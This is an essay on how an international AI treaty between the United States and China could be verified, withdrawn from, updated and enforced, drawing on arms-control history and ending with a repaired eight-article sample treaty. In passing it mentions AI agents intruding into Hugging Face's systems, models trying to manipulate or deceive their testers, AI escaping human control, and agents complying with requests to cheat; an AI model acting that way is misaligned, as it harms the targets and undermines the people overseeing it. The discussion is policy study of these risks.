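Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that monitoring often prevents agreement. A state needs to see enough of its rival's military to know that the rival is complying. But the rival will refuse if that much access would help an attacker. No treaty is possible if one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, even if both would rather not pay for an arms race.

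"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" examines Iraq after the 1991 Gulf war, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. By its estimate, these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows how inspections can threaten the security of the state being inspected. Saddam Hussein's government complained that UN weapons inspectors were spying, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to his security services. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq the month before. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have forbidden weapons, so full proof of his compliance would have exposed a weakness.

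The argument doesn't explain every failure, since governments sometimes reject arms control because they want the weapons. But it fits the missile agreements of 1972, which required no access beyond what satellites already provided. It also suggests that governments will find inspections of data centres hard to accept.

Cryptography could reduce this conflict by letting a government prove facts about its data without revealing the data. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could check compliance with an AI treaty this way and keep their secrets. Some Chinese scholars are also interested. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues for records that reveal tampering and for proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights, though mainly to check the safety of released models. But a cryptographic proof cannot show that a country has no hidden chips.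 For that, a government would have to reveal where its chips are, including those its armed forces use.

China may refuse even this. Drawing on his experience as an American diplomat, Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing is hesitant to offer the openness arms control requires. He compares China's position in AI to its nuclear policy, where it appears to be building up its forces before negotiating.

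Daley accepts Coe and Vaynman's argument and adds that better monitoring could make an AI agreement harder to reach. Suppose the United States needs 60 of every 100 records from a Chinese data centre to be confident of compliance, and China can safely share 70, so an agreement is possible. Better analysis might let the United States manage with 50 records, but it would also extract more secrets from each one. If China could then safely share only 40, an agreement would no longer be possible.

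China would also have to consider what future software might extract from records it had already handed over. If it shared less as a result, American officials would have more doubts and ask for more access, which would increase China's fear of spying. Daley calls for monitoring that can separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors collected. He knows of tests on six limited tasks, but none against a hostile state.

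Daley describes a plausible risk, but he has no measurements to show whether analysis will improve faster at detecting violations or at exposing secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes more hopefully that substantial preparation could reduce the problems of checking AI hardware to a level that nuclear negotiators have managed before. One preparation it recommends is to start early with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to.

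### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that agree on the technical facts can disagree about how much checking is enough. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union offered three. The United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors because instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. It had asked for about twenty visits a year in 1960 and later lowered the number, partly because instruments improved. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, apparently believed from a conversation with the American negotiator Arthur Dean that the United States would accept two or three. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

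Neither three nor seven visits could rule out cheating. Suppose 50 tremors a year look suspicious and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If one is a secret test, three visits have a 6 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If five are tests, the chance of finding at least one is 28 per cent with three visits and 55 per cent with seven. In practice inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they could still miss a test.

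Whether 28 or 55 per cent is adequate depends on what a government thinks the other side would gain from secret tests and how badly it wants the treaty. President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as likely spies and had already struggled to persuade his colleagues to accept three visits. American opponents of the ban correctly pointed out that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker signal, but Daley explains that the importance of this depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and how well a cheat could hide the digging.

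Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, later proposed a more practical standard, under which verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. For an AI treaty, governments would have to decide how large a secret training run must be to matter, what chance of missing one they can accept, and how quickly they need to detect it.

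### How long would a violation stay hidden?

Without cooperation, other governments would probably discover a deliberately hidden training run of 10^26 FLOP one to three years after it began. This estimate is a judgement, because there is no reliable record from which to calculate a detection lag for AI. Hundreds of people might know about the run, and its developers would be tempted to use a much better model, either of which could expose it. If a company sold the model, other governments could become suspicious within six months. A small, isolated team that used existing data centres might keep the secret much longer, as the Soviet germ-weapons programme did. Satellite images might show a new building before training started, but this would only show that a run was possible.

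If detection took even one year, a cheat whose training run lasted a hundred days would already have the finished model. Continuous monitoring of known sites could cut that delay to days or weeks, soon enough to stop the run, but it would not detect runs at sites the inspectors didn't know about.

Secret deployment would probably take longer to discover, perhaps two to five years if it used thousands of chips, because it needs no new building and the same chips may serve ordinary customers. Some uses would be discovered sooner if a victim reported them. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents within days, because its own computers had been the target. A model that analysed intelligence or designed weapons would have no such victim, and a small deployment might never be discovered.

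Copied weights are the hardest to detect unless somebody publishes them, in which case every government can know within hours. A theft could take months or years to discover, even though the victim has every reason to look. Russian hackers entered the network of the American software company SolarWinds in September 2019, and nobody exposed the operation until December 2020. If a government secretly gave a model to an ally, neither would have a reason to report it. Other states would then have to rely on a spy, a defector or a careless use of the model, and they could never safely conclude that no copy existed.

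## Which other arms-control provisions would work for AI?

Since a secret training run could stay hidden for years, each government would want to know before signing how it could withdraw. Most arms-control treaties have a supreme-interests clause that lets each party judge for itself whether events are grave enough to justify leaving. The events must relate to the subject of the treaty, and the party must normally give three or six months' notice.

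### How states have left

Only North Korea has used the withdrawal clause in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). It gave notice in March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites where the agency suspected hidden nuclear waste. It suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving and that only one day of notice remained. Many parties have never accepted this, and the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty.

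The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences without accusing anyone of breaking it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, saying that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue states". Russia called this a mistake. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty on nuclear missiles that had never entered into force.

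The treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) ended on 2 August 2019 after a long dispute about cheating. The United States had accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and in February 2019 it suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. On 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned, so much of the preparation must have taken place while the treaty was still in force.

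In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. The treaty requires six months' notice and a full explanation, but no extraordinary events, and a state at war cannot leave until the war ends. Ukraine, the state with the strongest reason to want mines, therefore could not leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the convention has no provision for suspension.

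### Does an exit clause make promises deeper or cheaper?

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Negotiators can't know how a treaty will turn out, so an easy way to leave makes more governments willing to join and may let them promise more. It also gives a dissatisfied party an alternative to cheating in secret. But a party may use the clause whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and if the others fear this, they have less reason to put effort into complying. In an earlier article, Helfer (2005) points out that a strict clause can also keep out governments that were never serious.

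States have withdrawn from only a small share of treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004, and all of them came from just 191 agreements. Most governments that can leave a treaty evidently don't. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, studied a random sample of agreements and found that the typical one has both a withdrawal clause and a limited duration. She notes that this fits poorly with the common view that states make promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

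Neither set of figures shows that exit clauses produce deeper commitments, because neither measures depth. The low rate of withdrawal is also less reassuring for AI. A fisheries treaty with eighty members can survive losing one, but a training ban would lose most of its value if the United States or China left. Still, Helfer's argument is persuasive for a treaty of this kind, because neither government is likely to accept a permanent limit on a technology it barely understands.

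The withdrawal clause should also cover the other parties. Under the Washington naval treaty of 1922, one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone two years later, so nobody had to go on complying after Japan left. An AI treaty could let every other party leave on the day the first one does.

### Three months or twelve?

The right notice period depends on how fast the technology moves. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, it grows over a notice period of n months by a factor of

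2^(n/d).

With a doubling time of four months, growth is by a factor of about 1.7 during a three-month notice period and eight during a twelve-month one. The table also shows a faster and a slower rate.

| Notice | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
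| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |

The rate is quite uncertain. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI models can do had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months towards the end of that period. The tests are mostly software tasks with clear right answers, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to an army. The figures are also for models whose developers are free to build larger ones. The models of parties that kept to a training limit would presumably improve more slowly.

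Long notice therefore hurts a state most when it wants to leave because of a rival outside the treaty, which can keep training while the state waits. Finke considers such a case, in which an outsider has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. That is shorter than in most treaties, and would rank at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau.

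A notice period mainly gives the remaining parties time to decide what to do. It would not restrain the leaver much, because the sample treaty limits only training. During the notice period, the leaver could lawfully gather chips, data and staff, as the United States prepared its missile in 2019, and start the training run as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

A longer withdrawal period can sometimes outlast the government that wanted to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election, and his successor rejoined. The United States was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). When Mr Trump gave notice again in 2025, the three-year bar no longer applied. Such a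 long wait would hardly work in an AI treaty, since few governments would agree to stay bound for four years while an outsider trained any model it wanted.

### Two designs for an AI treaty

Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty combines a standard supreme-interests clause with twelve months' notice and very unusual conditions. During those months, the departing state must help the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or make them permanently useless. Even then, the other parties may take "Protective Actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

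This clause would protect the other parties far better than an ordinary withdrawal clause if the departing state obeyed it. But a government that leaves because it thinks its survival is at stake would probably expel the inspectors and break the treaty rather than give up its chips. Helfer warns that overly strict exit terms can lead to widespread violations when compliance becomes more burdensome than the parties expected. The other parties' authority to act against a state that has left is also doubtful. A treaty may provide that some duties continue after withdrawal, but it can't override the UN Charter's limits on the use of force.

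Finke would instead have the agreement end after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI that escapes human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

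None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies how to tell when its purpose has been achieved, so there is little to copy. He compares several conditions that an AI treaty could use. A lack of AI accidents is easy to observe, but it is little evidence of what larger models would do, and somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents deliberately. Progress in safety research is a better measure of the danger, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

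Finke's plan also gives more power to whichever government wants the limits to end. That government can refuse an extension after five years, whereas under a treaty of unlimited duration it would have to persuade the others to change the treaty. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a refusal would spend the last year preparing for it.

Finke says he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington naval treaty and the disputes over withdrawal from the nuclear treaties. The naval treaty is a strange model, given Japan's violations. His plan is still the easier of the two to sign, and a government that dislikes it after three years can at least wait for a date when it will lawfully be free of it.

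### Talking, reporting and reviewing

The joint commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 settled several small disputes in private. In the 1970s the Americans complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar during missile tests, and the Soviets stopped. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid work on American missile silos, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. The commission could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was a real violation.

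A commission needs two governments that want to keep the treaty, and technical staff who can discuss the evidence. Under an AI treaty, it would have many questions to settle, such as whether two stages of training count as one run, or why a data centre's power use suddenly rose. It would need engineers from AI companies, because few officials know how a frontier model is trained.

Prompt notification can also prevent an accident from looking like an attack. Lamberth and Scharre recount how German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides abandoned their restraint about bombing cities. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing in public about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents likely to affect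 other countries.

Other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders even if the government responsible stays silent, but they can't detect stolen model weights this way. A government also can't report what its companies haven't told it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds some progress on company reporting. A California law requires developers to report serious incidents, including thefts of weights and loss of control over a model. New York's law gives them about 72 hours to report, and Chinese rules also require rapid reports. These reports go to domestic authorities, so a treaty would have to require governments to share the most serious ones with each other. It should also say that a report is not in itself an admission of breach, or governments will keep quiet.

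Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* doubts that the current dialogue can produce even a crisis mechanism in its next phase, let alone limits on models. That is a fair reading of the politics, but notification requires less of the two governments than any other provision in this section.

Review conferences move too slowly for AI. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years and often fail to agree on a text. Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It* would hold one every three years. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the largest run allowed under a fixed compute limit would match one that used 27 times as much compute with the original methods. After five years, it would match one that used 243 times as much. A yearly meeting of specialists would be more useful if it had the power to make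 changes.

### Changing the limit

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority of its parties tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. That majority must include most of the rich countries and most of the poor ones. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without a new round of ratification. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and by 1992 they had decided that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996.

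This worked because companies had found substitutes, so tighter limits cost less than expected. AI developers have no substitute for a larger model. Article XIV would let the treaty's technical staff change definitions and methods with the approval of a majority of the governing council, while full amendments would need every party's acceptance. Since a compute threshold can be presented as a definition, the United States or China could lose a vote on the central limit, which neither is likely to accept. Giving each country a veto, as in the version by Scher and colleagues, would bring back the risk of deadlock.

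Drafters could get around the veto by having the limit fall by half each year unless the United States and China agreed on another figure. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the most capable legal training run would still improve by 50% a year, or 7.6 times over five years, compared with 243 times under a fixed limit.

### Responding to a breach

The law of treaties already lets an injured party suspend a treaty after a material breach. A good suspension clause would add a procedure for using that right and a limit on it. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States made in 1936 had an "escalator clause" that let them raise their own limits if a state outside the treaty built larger ships. Japan refused to say what it was building, so in 1938 the three governments raised the maximum for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the rest of the treaty.

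An AI treaty could likewise let a party match a forbidden training run, and no more, after showing its evidence to the others. This would meet much of the need for a quick exit, because a government worried about one large foreign model could respond without leaving the treaty. But the escalator clause was hard to apply without inspections. Japan's new battleships displaced about 64,000 tons, and other governments, unable to inspect the shipyards, had trouble deciding what to match. A government that knew only that a rival had exceeded 10^26 FLOP would have the same trouble.

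Automatic sanctions would be harder to transfer to AI. When the UN Security Council agreed in 2015 to lift its sanctions on Iran, it arranged for them to return if a party to the nuclear deal reported a serious violation, unless the council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later, although Russia and China called their return invalid.

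The mechanism works only if sanctions already exist and the target can't block them. Both were true for Iran. The United States and China could each stop the UN Security Council from creating such a procedure against them, and few governments would enforce UN sanctions on either. Export controls are a partial substitute, since they can stop future deliveries but can't recover past ones. If the United States relaxed its limits on chip sales as part of the treaty, the limits could return automatically after a breach. China could do the same with the rare-earth metals that chip-makers need.

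### Criminal law, and duties after exit

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to make violations a crime, including violations by its citizens abroad. Governments have sometimes been slow to pass such laws. The United States passed its criminal statute on biological weapons in 1990, fifteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Governments have also written such laws too broadly. American prosecutors charged a woman under the chemical-weapons statute for spreading irritants on a rival's car door and letter box, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the statute did not cover her conduct.

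Criminal law suits AI fairly well because few companies can carry out a forbidden training run, and their engineers have careers to lose. A run on rented chips leaves contracts and bills as evidence. The law should protect employees who report violations. It should also apply to officials, although a prosecutor is unlikely to charge colleagues for a secret programme that the head of government ordered.

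Some treaty duties can continue after a state leaves. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after they end. An AI treaty could similarly require a former party to keep secret what it learned from inspections, to report escaped models and not to pass on weights. The last two duties would be the most likely to be obeyed, since a government that leaves to get ahead has its own reasons to keep its models to itself. A continuing ban on large training runs would have almost no chance of being obeyed by a state that had left to escape it.

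### Agreeing in advance when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, argues that the United States and China should agree on warning signs and on what each will do when they appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual growth in computing power. If the signs show a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* similarly suggests setting early-warning levels of capability below the red lines.

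A trigger based on what models can do would require the governments to agree only about catastrophe, which neither wants. It would also go out of date more slowly than one based on a number of calculations. Another government might notice a new data centre, but most of the warning signs, such as a model trying to deceive its testers, are visible only inside a company. A developer close to the trigger would also have a reason to stop looking for those signs.

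David Sacks, an adviser to Mr Trump, rejects any such deal with China. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Wagman answers the general objection by arguing that verification need not be perfect if cheating is risky and has serious enough consequences. The signs in her proposal would have to be much more precise to meet even that standard. The parties could agree, for instance, that when a model completes half of a fixed set of month-long research tasks without help, its developer will stop all larger runs for sixty days while specialists from both countries repeat the test. Until they have something like this, each government will judge for itself whether safeguards are keeping up and will be inclined to think its own are.

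### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes building the restraint into a government's own AI agents. Under the sample treaty, an agent told to arrange a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would decline.

The proposal addresses a real problem, because agents may replace the people who would have objected to a secret programme or exposed it. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that loyal agents indifferent to law would have no moral objections, would not fear prosecution and would be less inclined to leak. It cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Agents that refuse unlawful orders would restore part of the restraint that human staff provide.

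The paper goes further and calls the method a verifiable way for states to guarantee their conduct with less intrusive inspection. This claim is much less convincing. Suppose China announced that all its government's AI agents would obey the sample treaty. The United States would want to test them itself and confirm that the model it had tested was the one in use. Devices that take digital fingerprints of the work in a data centre might help show this, at least on chips China had declared. But the United States would also need to know that China had no unrestricted copy elsewhere and that no human engineer was doing the forbidden job. For that, it would have to account for nearly all of China's chips. If it could do that, it could also check the training limit directly and would hardly need to rely on the agents' obedience.

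An official could also mislead agents by dividing a forbidden run into ten pieces and giving each to a different agent, so that none would see a violation. An agent trained in China might well adopt China's reading of an ambiguous clause. The method works best for a government that intends to comply and wants to keep its own agencies from violating the treaty, or for treaties about what agents themselves do, such as a ban on attacking hospitals' computers.

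### What carries over

| Provision | Carries over to AI? | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme-interests clause | With changes | The others may leave on the same day |
| Fixed term | Yes | Developers will prepare for the end |
| Certified disarmament of a departing state | No | A state that leaves out of fear will not give up its chips |
| Consultative commission | Yes | Needs engineers as well as diplomats |
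| Incident notification | With changes | Companies must first report to their governments |
| Review conference | With changes | Yearly, with power to act |
| Power to update limits | With changes | The limit falls unless both main parties agree otherwise |
| Reciprocal suspension | With changes | A party may match the breach and no more |
| Automatic UN sanctions | No | Both main parties have a veto |
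| National criminal law | Yes | Weak against a government's own programme |
| Duties after withdrawal | With changes | Only those the leaver has its own reasons to keep |
| Agreed warning signs | With changes | Needs exact tests that both sides can repeat |
| Treaty-following agents as proof of compliance | No | Nobody could rule out unrestricted copies |

### The sample treaty, repaired

A better version of the sample treaty might have eight articles.

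1. No party may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction, or a foreign subsidiary of its companies, to do so. The count includes all computation that has changed the model's weights or produced its training data.
2. The limit falls by half each year unless the United States and China agree on another figure.
3. No party may give anyone a readable copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or the key to an encrypted one, or allow its companies to do so. This includes altered copies. Each party must protect such models from theft.
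4. Each party must make violations a crime and protect people who report them.
5. Each party must declare its large data centres and the chips in them, must not hide them, and must admit the other parties' inspectors to an agreed number of sites a year.
6. A commission meets every three months, or within a week at any party's request. Parties must tell it within 72 hours about a stolen or escaped model covered by Article 3.
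7. A party with strong evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, has exceeded the limit may present it to the commission. After thirty days it may train a model of the same size, and so may the others.
8. The treaty lasts five years, and the parties may renew it. A party may leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, and the others may leave on the same day. Article 3 and the duty to report incidents bind a former party for another five years.

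Six months is longer than Finke's four months, but under Article 7 a party could respond faster to a rival's large model without leaving the treaty. After thirty days of consultation and a hundred-day training run, it could match that model in a little over four months.

The new text is more complicated than the old one, and each added article is another provision that negotiators could reject. Lamberth and Scharre find that countries have complied better with simple bans in wartime, though they add that the United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated treaties in peacetime, when only two governments had to agree.

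Article 5 would be the hardest provision to obtain because it would let Chinese and American officials into each other's data centres. Such provisions are normal in arms control, and 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements in Koremenos's sample go further by involving an international organisation in monitoring. If the parties removed Article 5, the rest could still enter into force, but governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors to decide when to use Article 7. A government that used it on bad intelligence would be the first to exceed the limit.
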